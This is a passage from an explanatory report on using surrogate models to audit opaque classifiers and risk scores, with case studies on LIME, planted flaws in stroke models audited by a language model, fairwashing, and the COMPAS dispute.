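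The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs. The classifier got eight right but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations.

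| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and answering the same questions twice can lead people to change their answers. Nearly half of the students had already thought of snow, though all of them had guessed at other patterns too. Still, it's hard to believe that a second look alone would have brought 13 more students to the same answer.

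*LIMEtree* (2020) later questioned whether snow matters in the husky photograph. LIME can hide a patch by filling it with its average colour, but snow filled this way still looks like snow, so the output may hardly change. The objection seems to concern an ordinary classifier with many classes, not the deliberately flawed one that Ribeiro and colleagues trained. It doesn't overturn their result, but it means a local surrogate can understate a flaw because of how the software alters the input.

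Two further experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues were closer to a developer's work. They compared the classifier of posts about atheism and Christianity, which relied on words from message headers, with a version trained after they removed many of those words by hand. On the original test posts, the first version was 94.0 percent accurate and the cleaned one 88.6 percent. On 1,638 web pages on the same subjects, the first was 57.3 percent accurate and the cleaned one 69.0 percent. Anyone going by test accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier, but most of the crowd workers who compared explanations of the two chose the better one. These workers had no training in machine learning and saw only a few explained posts. LIME helped them more than a simpler method that deletes influential words until the output changes, but that method also worked, so a surrogate wasn't strictly necessary.

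In the other experiment, workers marked words that they thought the worse classifier shouldn't use, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without them. After three rounds, its accuracy on the web pages had risen, although the workers had never seen those pages. The three rounds took a worker about 11 minutes in total. This is better evidence than a change in opinion because it shows that the removed words had been harming the classifier. However, the task suited the workers because picking out header words takes no special knowledge.

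### Readable models trained beside the network

*Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Neural networks were the most accurate. A rule-learning program trained on the same records produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk. The pattern was real because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment made them less likely to die. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home.

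The program had learned the rules from patient outcomes, not from the network's outputs, so the rules were not a surrogate. The researchers reasonably inferred that a network trained on the same records must have learned the same pattern. Today an overseer could check this by switching the asthma field on and off in otherwise identical records. The project decided against using the network, partly because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that the rules didn't include. A surrogate fitted to the network might have shown some of those.

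The Pong case is similar, except that the researchers did test the networks. In this Atari video game, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent whose decisions people can follow. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distance and speed, and chooses its move with a decision tree. The tree revealed that the agent was largely ignoring the ball and placing its paddle according to the height of the opponent's. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the heights of the paddle and the ball are more than 99 percent correlated.

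The tree was a surrogate only for a small network inside the readable agent, not for the ordinary deep agents, which learn to play from the pixels on the screen. To test whether the deep agents had the same habit, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it in play. The deep agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that matter most to a decision, had marked the ball and both paddles, so they would have reassured anyone who relied on them.

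An invisible opponent also makes the screen look unlike anything the agent saw in training, and a deep agent might fail for that reason alone. Scores also fall in another altered version, where the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the approach to other games, using changes that should make a game no harder for people, such as stopping all the traffic in a game about crossing a road. Human players' scores rose on 13 of 15 altered games. Even IMPALA, the deep agent that coped best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them.

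Blüml and colleagues argue that only altering the game can explicitly show that an agent relies on a shortcut. But if deep agents fail after many different changes, a failure after one of them is weaker evidence of which shortcut they used. The Pong experiments show that deep agents need the opponent to look and move as usual. The more specific claim, that they follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, is plausible but less well supported.

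Delfosse and colleagues fixed the readable agent by removing the opponent from its inputs, after which it could play whether or not the opponent was visible. This did not help the deep agents. The researchers got the idea of what to test on the deep agents from the readable agent, and a model trained on the same task can provide such ideas without being faithful to the network.

### Comparing the surrogate with what really happened

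A reader who sees that a surrogate assigns more risk to older borrowers can't tell from the surrogate alone whether this is a bias or a fact about borrowers. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, therefore fit two additive models to the same records. One is a surrogate, which learns to reproduce the risk scores of an opaque model. The other learns the real outcomes, such as who defaulted on a loan. Because both models are additive, a reader can take the two curves for a feature and subtract one from the other:

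difference for feature i = sᵢ(xᵢ) − oᵢ(xᵢ),

where s is the surrogate's curve and o is the outcome model's. If the difference is positive at age 25, for example, the opaque model treats 25-year-olds as riskier than the outcomes warrant. Tan and colleagues put a confidence interval around each difference so that readers don't mistake noise for bias. Where scores and outcomes aren't on comparable scales, they first transform the scores.

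They checked the surrogate half of the method on two scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 recorded features, the surrogate recovered these weights and gave the other features zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said the score used only eight of them. The surrogate's curves were flat for the other eight, which included race and sex.

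These tests show that the surrogate can reveal which features a score uses. They don't show that the comparison finds biases, because neither score had a known bias. A flat curve for race means that race adds nothing once the other features are known. It doesn't rule out bias, because a score can disadvantage a racial group through features that correlate with race, such as income. Tan and colleagues make this point about models that leave race out. They include race in the surrogate in the hope of exposing such bias, but if the data also contain the correlated features, the surrogate may assign the effect to them.

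In the other two cases, Tan and colleagues looked for unknown problems. They had only a table of scores and outcomes and couldn't query the opaque models, so their findings remain hypotheses. Records from Lending Club, an online lender, showed that having a mortgage in 2007 or 2008 raised the risk of default more than having one later. The surrogate of the lender's ratings showed a much smaller effect, and Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender was slow to update its model during the housing crisis. They also applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. The next section discusses its disputed surrogate.

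For Tan and colleagues, a key advantage is that auditors don't have to decide in advance which features to suspect. They can compare every curve with the outcome model's, so a bias can stand out even if nobody had thought of it. But the comparison inherits any bias in the outcomes. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests will look fair when compared with a model of arrests.

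### Controlled tests with spurious signals

Researchers sometimes plant a flaw and count how many people find it, because success stories can't show how often people miss one. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, using pictures in which all the birds appeared against sky and all the dogs against bamboo forest. The network could then label the backgrounds alone with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned the spurious link between background and animal.

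In a computer comparison of 15 explanation methods, all of them gave weight to the background. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both fit local surrogates, scored 0.88 and 0.78 for similarity to a reference map of the background's influence, where 1 means identical. So a local surrogate can show that a model relies on the background.

It is less clear that people would act on what they saw. In a separate user study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They rated whether they would recommend each network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw explanations from one of three methods that score pixels by how sensitive the network's output is to them. None of these methods is a surrogate. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network, and 2, 2 and 3 for a network that relied on backgrounds. Most participants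 said that the explanations for the second network didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it.

The participants more firmly rejected networks with other defects, such as one trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that the outputs were wrong. A network that relies on a spurious signal can give the right output on every picture a tester looks at, so the tester may have no such clue.

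In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared people who knew what kind of flaw to look for with people who did not. They randomly assigned 200 people to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Everyone then rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. Some saw SmoothGrad, which averages the output's sensitivity to each pixel over several noisy copies of the picture. Others saw TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Others saw influence functions, which identify the training images that most affected an output. A control group saw only the outputs. The table gives the median ratings.

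| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Flawed network, not told | Sound network, told | Flawed network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The people who hadn't been told did not reject the flawed network, whichever method they used. The explanations may have made them slightly more cautious, since their median rating was 3, compared with 4 in the control group. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influence functions also gave the sound network a 3. Among those who had been told, only TCAV users rejected the flawed network.

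Experiments without human participants help explain why. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of one age group and trained a network on them. An explanation of a single image could expose the flaw only if the image contained the tag and the explanation was for the age group linked to it. When the spurious signal was a slightly blurred background, the methods that highlight pixels mostly failed even on blurred images. These methods also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag in networks that didn't use it.

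Neither study gave participants a surrogate, so the evidence about surrogates is indirect. The closest method was influence functions, which Adebayo and colleagues computed on a linear model trained to mimic the network, but participants saw only the training images it picked out. The findings probably carry over to LIME fairly well, since LIME also explains one input at a time and can't show a tag that isn't in that input. A global surrogate covers many inputs at once, so it might reveal a signal that a reader would miss in single cases, but neither study tested this.

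### Planted flaws in 32 stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra as an auditor that produces global surrogates. The audited models predicted one of two outcomes for stroke patients within six months, either death alone or a combined outcome of death or dependence on others. For each outcome, Liu and Yang trained a neural network, a logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and an additive model called an explainable boosting machine, using 25 facts recorded about patients in a large 1990s trial.

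They kept these eight models clean and made three flawed copies of each, which gave 32 models in total. Each copy had one flaw, added to the model's output f(x) as an extra term:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x).

The output is in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a predicted risk p. The flaws were of three kinds:

- **An underestimated subgroup.** δ is −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women with a particular type of severe stroke. This turns a predicted risk of 50 percent into 27 percent.
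- **A reversed risk factor.** δ turns the effect of an established risk factor around, so that drowsiness, for example, appears to protect patients.
- **An implausible step.** δ is +1 or −1 for every patient above an arbitrary cut-off, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

GPT-6 Astra could write code and query a model on any patients it invented, but could not see the model's weights or the planted term. It audited each model three times in separate sessions, with a median of 12 calls to its tool. Each time, it had to return a surrogate and a list of problems in a form that a program could check. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to report but didn't mention planted flaws.

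The surrogates had a mean R-squared of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for additive models that Liu and Yang fitted themselves. The neural networks were the hardest to copy, with a mean of 0.941. The surrogates were more faithful but longer. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two inputs, while the simpler models had 42. Liu and Yang say that the long surrogates can be tested, but that a clinician could not read them at a glance.

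GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. The three audits of each model always agreed, so it found the flaw in 23 of 24 models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 80 to 99 percent. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, it listed the planted flaw first among the problems.

Of the 1,089 problems on the lists that a program could check, 60 percent failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance, far more than the 10 percent they had expected. To pass, a problem had to appear in the model's average behaviour with a size of at least 0.25 log-odds. Many reports instead described a small jump at one cut-off or an effect in one type of patient. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failures by what the models really did.

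| Result for the reported problem | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| In the model on average, but below 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5 percent of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all of the 412 smaller problems were steps in the boosted trees and explainable boosting machines. Both kinds of model are built out of steps, so their predicted risk jumps slightly at many ages and blood pressures. The median jump was 0.15, and Liu and Yang set no lower limit when they counted a report as true but small. Most of the failed reports therefore described something real that a doctor might reasonably ignore. Only 15 percent of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model.

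The order of the list was less helpful when the model was clean. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in 6 of these audits and was absent from the model in 11. An overseer doesn't know beforehand which models are flawed, so even the first item on a list needs checking. The checks are easy to run because they need only more queries to the model, with no data on patients' outcomes.

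Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to look for the three kinds of flaw. It found all 24 flaws, and all its reports passed the check. The comparison was uneven, because Liu and Yang knew what the flaws looked like, gave the program a list of established risk factors and had it use the same measures as the check. But the result shows that finding known kinds of flaw among known inputs doesn't require a language model.

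### What the surrogates added

Liu and Yang's result doesn't show that a surrogate with an R-squared of 0.976 exposes 96 percent of flaws. GPT-6 Astra queried the audited models directly throughout, and every audit produced both a surrogate and a list of problems. We therefore can't tell how many flaws GPT-6 Astra would have found without writing a surrogate, or from the surrogate alone. Nor can we tell how many a clinician would find with a surrogate, because no person tried to find flaws by reading the 128 terms.

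The purpose-written program better shows what a surrogate is needed for. It looked for reversed risk factors by measuring how the model's output changed with the factor, averaged over patients, and for steps by varying one input and checking for a jump in the average output. Neither search uses a surrogate, and together they covered 16 of the 24 flaws.

For the other eight, the underestimated subgroups, the program did use a simple surrogate. It fitted an additive model, which gives each input a separate effect, to the audited model's outputs, then searched for groups of patients where the audited model departed from this fit. The flaws were where the two models disagreed, and someone who read only the surrogate would have missed them because an additive model can't represent interactions between inputs.

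The same goes for the 42-term models that Liu and Yang fitted for comparison. These allowed for two interactions between inputs, neither of which matched any of the eight planted subgroups, yet their R-squared never fell below 0.90. The postcode problem from the loan example also occurs here, in models trained on real patients' data. An overseer with both the surrogate and the network can look for such groups by checking where their predictions differ most, which is more informative than reading the rules or the fidelity score.

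GPT-6 Astra's longer surrogates had room for products of inputs, so they could have included many of the subgroups. However, a person might not pick out the important product from among 25.

### Why it helps to know what to look for

Someone who already suspects a particular flaw can test for it with an ordinary experiment, without using a surrogate or having to recognise anything strange in an explanation. A doctor who wonders how a model treats asthma can switch the asthma field in a thousand patient records and see which way the predicted risk moves. Someone who worries that a model relies on hospital tags can add a tag to each of a hundred X-rays and see whether the predictions change.

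If nobody suspects the flaw, people first have to come across an input that shows it. If 2 percent of loan applications come from a postcode that the network treats unfairly, an examiner who reads local explanations of ten random applications has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, of seeing at least one from that postcode. Ribeiro and colleagues improve on random selection with a procedure that chooses inputs whose explanations cover as many important features as possible. This helped their crowd workers, but the procedure treats features as important when they have large weights across many explanations, so a feature that matters in only a few cases gets low priority.

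The person also has to recognise the flaw. The asthma rule alarmed people because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A non-specialist might not have noticed the problem. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' tests with simulated users leaves this step out. They added ten artificial features that predicted the class in the training data but not in the final test, and assumed that a user would distrust any of these features that appeared in an explanation. Under that assumption, LIME was good at identifying the better of two classifiers. This shows that LIME displayed the bad features, but not that a real person would have known they were bad.

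Even an expert may not be able to tell from a model whether an unexpected pattern is an error. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean stroke models that weren't established medical knowledge, and Liu and Yang tested them on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11 percent held up, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A faithful surrogate also reproduces the noise a model has learned, so its reader may have to investigate dozens of surprises, most of them medically meaningless.

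A program can do part of the searching if there is a list of what might matter. A computer can quickly check all 300 pairs and 2,300 triples of 25 inputs, and all the flaws to be found in Liu and Yang's study involved inputs on such a list. Their prompt named the three kinds of problem, so they acknowledge that the study doesn't show what a language model would find without that help. Audits of language models with hidden behaviours, the subject of a later section, are harder partly because nobody can list all the behaviours to test.

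Readable models have their clearest advantage in finding bugs and biases. Nobody had asked about asthma or the opponent's paddle before they appeared in a set of rules and a decision tree. But a flaw will show up only if it involves features that the readable model can express and is common enough to survive the simplification. The loan network's treatment of one postcode would be too rare. An examiner could still find it by having a program vary each of the network's 40 fields and all 780 pairs of them, including those the five rules don't mention. A network that reads X-rays has no such list of fields, and people may never think to test the effect of a blurred background.

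## Can a surrogate copy a network's outputs and still misstate its reasons?

In the earlier loan example, the network goes by the age of an applicant's bank account, while its surrogate goes by job tenure. If the applicants with three years in the same job were exactly those with three years at the same bank, the surrogate could have 100 percent fidelity and still be wrong about why the network approves people. Testing it on more applications of the same kind would never reveal the mistake.

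### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this can happen. Their example has two features, x₁ and x₂. Readers want the network to use x₁ (a desired feature) and would object if it used x₂ (a prohibited one). The value of x₁ comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, and x₂ always equals x₁. The network *f* and the surrogate *g* are

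f(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

g(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The two features are equal on every input that occurs, so *f* and *g* always agree and fidelity is exactly 1. But the network uses only the prohibited feature, while the surrogate uses only the desired one.

The features don't have to be identical for this to be a problem. If both are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the fidelity of *g* is

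1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is about 86 percent when the correlation is 0.9 and 95.5 percent when it is 0.99. With no correlation it is 50 percent, the same as guessing.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's second theorem covers networks in general. A surrogate that leaves out the prohibited features can still match the network if it can reconstruct them from the permitted ones, as a rule about postcodes can stand in for a rule about race. The theorem limits how much fidelity is lost this way. Suppose the best surrogate of any kind disagrees with the network on 2 percent of inputs, a second network with no access to the prohibited features disagrees with the first on 1 percent, and describing this second network in acceptable terms adds another 0.5 percent. Then some acceptable-looking surrogate disagrees with the original network on at most 2 + (2 × 1) + 0.5 = 4.5 percent of inputs, which is close enough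 for readers who tolerate a gap of 5 percent. The 1 percent counts twice because the proof goes from the original network to the second one and back.

Both theorems assume a very simple reader, who trusts a network whenever its surrogate is faithful enough, mentions the desired features, and omits the prohibited ones. An experiment is needed to test whether real readers behave this way.

### What 41 law students trusted

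Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions. They first asked the students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted the model to ignore race and gender, and to consider whether the defendant had been in jail or failed to appear in court before.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that the students ought to reject. It used race and gender, ignored the two desired features, and predicted with 83 percent accuracy whether a defendant would flee or commit a new crime. The model was itself a set of if-then rules, so some students could read it directly. They also fitted three surrogates to it. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model or one surrogate, and asked whether the students trusted the model enough to deploy it.

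| What the students saw | Race and gender | Past jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The percentages imply groups of about ten, so each is a rough estimate. Even so, about 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender trusted the model, compared with about 15 of the 19 who didn't. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference that large. The difference between 70 and 88 percent could easily be chance, although Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that the desired features won some students over. Most of the reasons students wrote down concerned race and gender. Warning students beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes,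 evidently did little to protect them.

Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately removed race and gender from the features that two of the surrogates could use, so their results don't show that seven in ten surrogates of biased models are misleading. But a developer might leave out the same features without meaning to mislead anyone, for instance because the company doesn't let its analysts see customers' race. A fitting method that allows only a few features may also have to choose one from a correlated group, and the fidelity score doesn't indicate which one the network uses.

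A surrogate that omits race could match this model on 98.2 percent of defendants for either of two reasons. The other features might reconstruct race and gender well, which is Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanation, or race and gender might change few of the model's decisions. The fidelity score doesn't distinguish between them. Under the second explanation, the surrogate would be nearly right about the decisions, but it would still disagree with the model on 180 of 10,000 defendants, and race could have decided every one of those cases.

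The six students who weren't in the main experiment used interactive software to explore several explanations of the same model. They could ask, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. With so few people, the true rate of trust could be anywhere from under 1 percent to 64 percent, so this is weak evidence that interaction solves the problem. Interaction plausibly helps, but mainly because the students could ask about race, which they already cared about.

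### How much unfairness can a surrogate hide?

A company could exploit this. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines its title word as promoting a false impression that a model is fair. The paper describes a hypothetical company that expects an audit and shows the auditor a surrogate that is fairer than the real model.

Aïvodji and colleagues measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often a model gives the favourable output. On American census data, a model that predicted whether people had high incomes had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. They found a rule list that agreed with the model on 90.8 percent of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. On data about reoffending in Florida, the model had a gap of 17 points between racial groups. The rule list they found there had a gap of 8 points, but it agreed with the model on only 74.8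 percent of people, which should make an auditor suspicious.

A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), had more worrying results. They used four datasets, several kinds of model and four measures of unfairness, and in every combination they found a surrogate with less than half the model's unfairness. Fidelity stayed above 92 percent for the census data, 96 percent for a bank's marketing calls, 90 percent for credit-card defaults and 81 percent for reoffending. However, the original credit-card models had gaps of only 1 to 4 points, so there was little unfairness to hide. The reoffending models had by far the largest gaps, mostly above 20 points, and were also the hardest to disguise.

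An auditor can't reliably catch such a surrogate by testing it on people the company hasn't seen or by waiting until the company updates its model. The surrogates did about as well on new people, and one that matched a neural network on 95 percent of people also matched three other kinds of model on 93 to 95 percent.

A little arithmetic shows why fidelity offers so little protection. Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the network on a share ε of people, and the smaller of the two groups makes up a share *q* of everyone. In the worst case, all the disagreements fall in the smaller group and push in the same direction, so the surrogate misstates the gap by

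ε / q.

If a surrogate has 94 percent fidelity and the two groups are equal in size, its estimate of the gap between them can be off by up to 0.06/0.5, or 12 percentage points. If the smaller group is a tenth of the population, the error can reach 60 points, and an auditor would need 99.9 percent fidelity to be sure of the gap to within one point.

But an auditor who has the network's outputs can count how many people in each group it approves, so this kind of fairwashing works on people who see only the surrogate and its fidelity score. To help them, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest computing the range of unfairness among all surrogates with similar fidelity. If some of these surrogates look fair and others don't, no single one is good evidence of whether the network is fair. The range was wider for the census data than for the data on reoffending, which fits the finding that unfairness was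 easier to hide in the census data.

### The dispute over COMPAS

A surrogate that gives the wrong reasons can also raise a false alarm. This may have happened with COMPAS, a reoffending score that courts across the United States use.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the logistic regression it fitted to predict whether a defendant's score was medium or high rather than low. The inputs were race, sex, age, number of previous offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years. The regression was in effect a surrogate for COMPAS, though an impure one, since COMPAS scores defendants before anyone can know whether they will reoffend. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white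 defendants who matched them on the other inputs to get a medium or high score. For the separate violent crime score, the figure was 77 percent.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that the regression misrepresented how COMPAS uses age. COMPAS's documentation gives a formula for the violence score that has no term for race and multiplies age by a fixed weight. According to the documentation, only current age and age at first arrest can lower a score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to people with no prior record who were just arrested for the first time, and a plot of these lowest scores against age should be a straight line.

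The plot was a curve, with the general score falling by 0.056 points for each year of age up to about 33, but by only 0.021 after about 50. The violence score fell by 0.205 points a year until about 22, then by 0.070 a year until the mid-thirties. ProPublica's regression had treated defendants as the same age if they fell in the same band (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45). If Black defendants in a band were younger on average than white ones, the regression would have attributed some of the effect of age to race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) said in a preprint with the same title that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age, so the objection is sometimes put that way. The journal version corrects this to the three bands.

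Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder using criminal history and age, with and without race. Leaving out race raised the typical error by only about 2 to 3 percent. They hypothesize that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This part of their case is weaker than the part about age. Lakkaraju and Bastani's theorems show that a model without race can do nearly as well as one with it because other features stand in for race. A small change in average error can also conceal a noticeable difference between groups. For the general score, the most accurate method had an error of 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it. About half of the defendants in ProPublica's sample were Black. If race were unrelated to the other inputs, a difference of δ points between Black defendants and everyone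 else would account for the change in error when

δ²/4 = 0.521² − 0.506²,

which gives a δ of about 0.25. This is a rough calculation, but a quarter of a point is as much as four years of age makes to the score of someone in their twenties. The difference wouldn't have to come from race itself, because COMPAS also uses questionnaire answers about work and education that may correlate with race.

ProPublica had already defended its regression against Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, which was then called Northpointe. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* calls the regressions misspecified and the finding of racial bias false. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica replied that it wanted to know whether a racial gap in scores remained after controlling for other factors, not to predict who would reoffend. It found that a gap did remain. This reply is a fair answer to the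 company's complaint, but it doesn't address the shape of the age curve.

ProPublica's other main finding doesn't rely on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45 percent of the Black defendants and 23 percent of the white ones. Rudin and colleagues answer that a score based only on age would be just as unfair by this measure. That matters for explaining the difference in error rates, but the difference exists regardless of how COMPAS arrives at its scores.

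The company objected to Rudin and colleagues' analysis too. According to the researchers' rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the company called the formula in its guide informal and said transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age. The company also pointed out that when the researchers tested whether the remainder still depended on age, they removed age from the inputs but kept age at first arrest, which is correlated with it. The researchers replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

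Unmeasured inputs cause a similar problem for Tan and colleagues' additive surrogate of COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues think the surrogate has the right form, but the public data omit all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse. If older defendants tend to answer those questions differently, the surrogate's curve for age will include the effect of their answers. The surrogate could then predict the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS uses age.

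There is good evidence that age has a curved effect, so the 45 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of what race adds to a score. That doesn't mean the true figure is zero. Everyone outside the company had to work from a table of past scores and couldn't change one answer on a questionnaire to see how the COMPAS score changed.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

Researchers can change the input to language models, which lets them measure agreement on reasons separately from agreement on answers. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They use "surrogate" to mean an open model that researchers study in place of a closed one, not a model trained to imitate it. Their results are still relevant here because training a surrogate on outputs alone also doesn't directly train it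 to use the same evidence as the network.

They distinguish three levels of fidelity:

- **Prediction fidelity** is agreement on outputs. For a yes-or-no question, they compared how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no".
- **Attribution fidelity** is agreement on what matters in the input. They deleted one sentence at a time and compared how far each model's output moved.
- **Mechanistic fidelity** is agreement on internal processing, such as which words a model's attention mechanism weights most, or how its internal state changes when a sentence is missing.

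The table gives the median squared correlation between pairs of models on 3,270 yes-or-no questions, where 1 is perfect agreement. The mechanistic rows cover only the five open models whose internals the study examined.

| What they compared | Median agreement |
|---|---|
| Outputs | 0.72 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.45 |
| Effect of deleting a single word | 0.17 |
| Average attention | 0.90 |
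| Size of the change in internal state | 0.84 |
| Direction of that change, relative to the answer | 0.20 |

Two models can give similar answers, and even have very similar attention patterns, while relying on different parts of the text. One model's attention barely predicted which sentences mattered to another, with a median squared correlation of 0.002. An auditor who found matching attention in the two models would have learned almost nothing about whether they reached their answers for the same reasons.

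The gap between 0.72 and 0.45 may partly reflect the models' accuracy, since two models that usually answer correctly will agree on most questions. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "yes", agreement on outputs fell to 0.50, while agreement on deletions was 0.43. For "no" questions the figures were 0.41 and 0.43. On questions that both models got right, agreement was higher on deletions than on outputs. Models therefore don't always agree more on answers than on reasons, and one kind of fidelity isn't a safe substitute for another.

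They also found a partial way to tell when one model's reasons will carry over to another. They used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o, an older closed model from OpenAI, and ranked questions by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, that sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o 82 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent by chance and 63 percent for a simple word-overlap method. On the remaining questions, the match was only 47 percent. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions on which the two models relied most on the same sentence.

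Eshbaugh shows that a fidelity score can also miss whether the patterns a network has learned still work. In the experiment on Californian house prices, the network predicted actual prices better than the linear surrogate did on homes from the middle of the income range, with a typical error of 0.52 compared with 0.72. On homes from the richest tenth, which neither model had seen in training, the network's error rose to 0.93, while the surrogate's was 0.84. The surrogate was about as faithful to the network on both groups, so the fidelity score alone would not have revealed that the network had become less accurate than the surrogate.

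### Querying inputs where the features disagree

In Lakkaraju and Bastani's two-feature example, a single query shows that the surrogate differs from the network. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the network outputs 0 and the surrogate outputs 1. The two features are always equal in the data, so an auditor has to construct this input.

An auditor can run the equivalent test on the bail model by changing only the race in real defendants' records. If some decisions change, a surrogate that leaves out race has misstated the model's reasons. If none change, the model may still be using a stand-in for race, such as postcode, so the auditor should also change the postcode while keeping race fixed. This second test shows whether the model uses postcodes, but people still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

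An auditor can start with the cases on which two surrogates disagree. The bail surrogate that used race disagreed with the model on 1.1 percent of defendants, and the one that replaced race and gender with past jail and missed court dates disagreed on 1.8 percent. The two surrogates can therefore disagree on at most 2.9 percent, or about 230 of the roughly 8,000 defendants in the test data. The output is either "risky" or "not risky", so whenever the surrogates disagree, exactly one of them matches the model. An auditor would learn more from changing race in those records than from checking another thousand cases on which the surrogates agree.

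This approach has limits. Changing one feature alone can produce an absurd record, such as a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 15 years, and a network's response to it may be poor evidence of how it treats real people. Chlenski and colleagues give a similar warning about deleting sentences. The auditor also needs to run the model and see enough of its output. Chlenski and colleagues' test needs the probabilities behind each answer, so they had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't give users those probabilities.

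The agencies that use COMPAS are best placed to run such a test. The company says these agencies have full access to the variables and the scoring process. If so, an agency could score the same questionnaire twice, changing only the answer about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, and see how much the score changes.

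## Does fidelity hold on rare and unfamiliar inputs, and can it be guaranteed?

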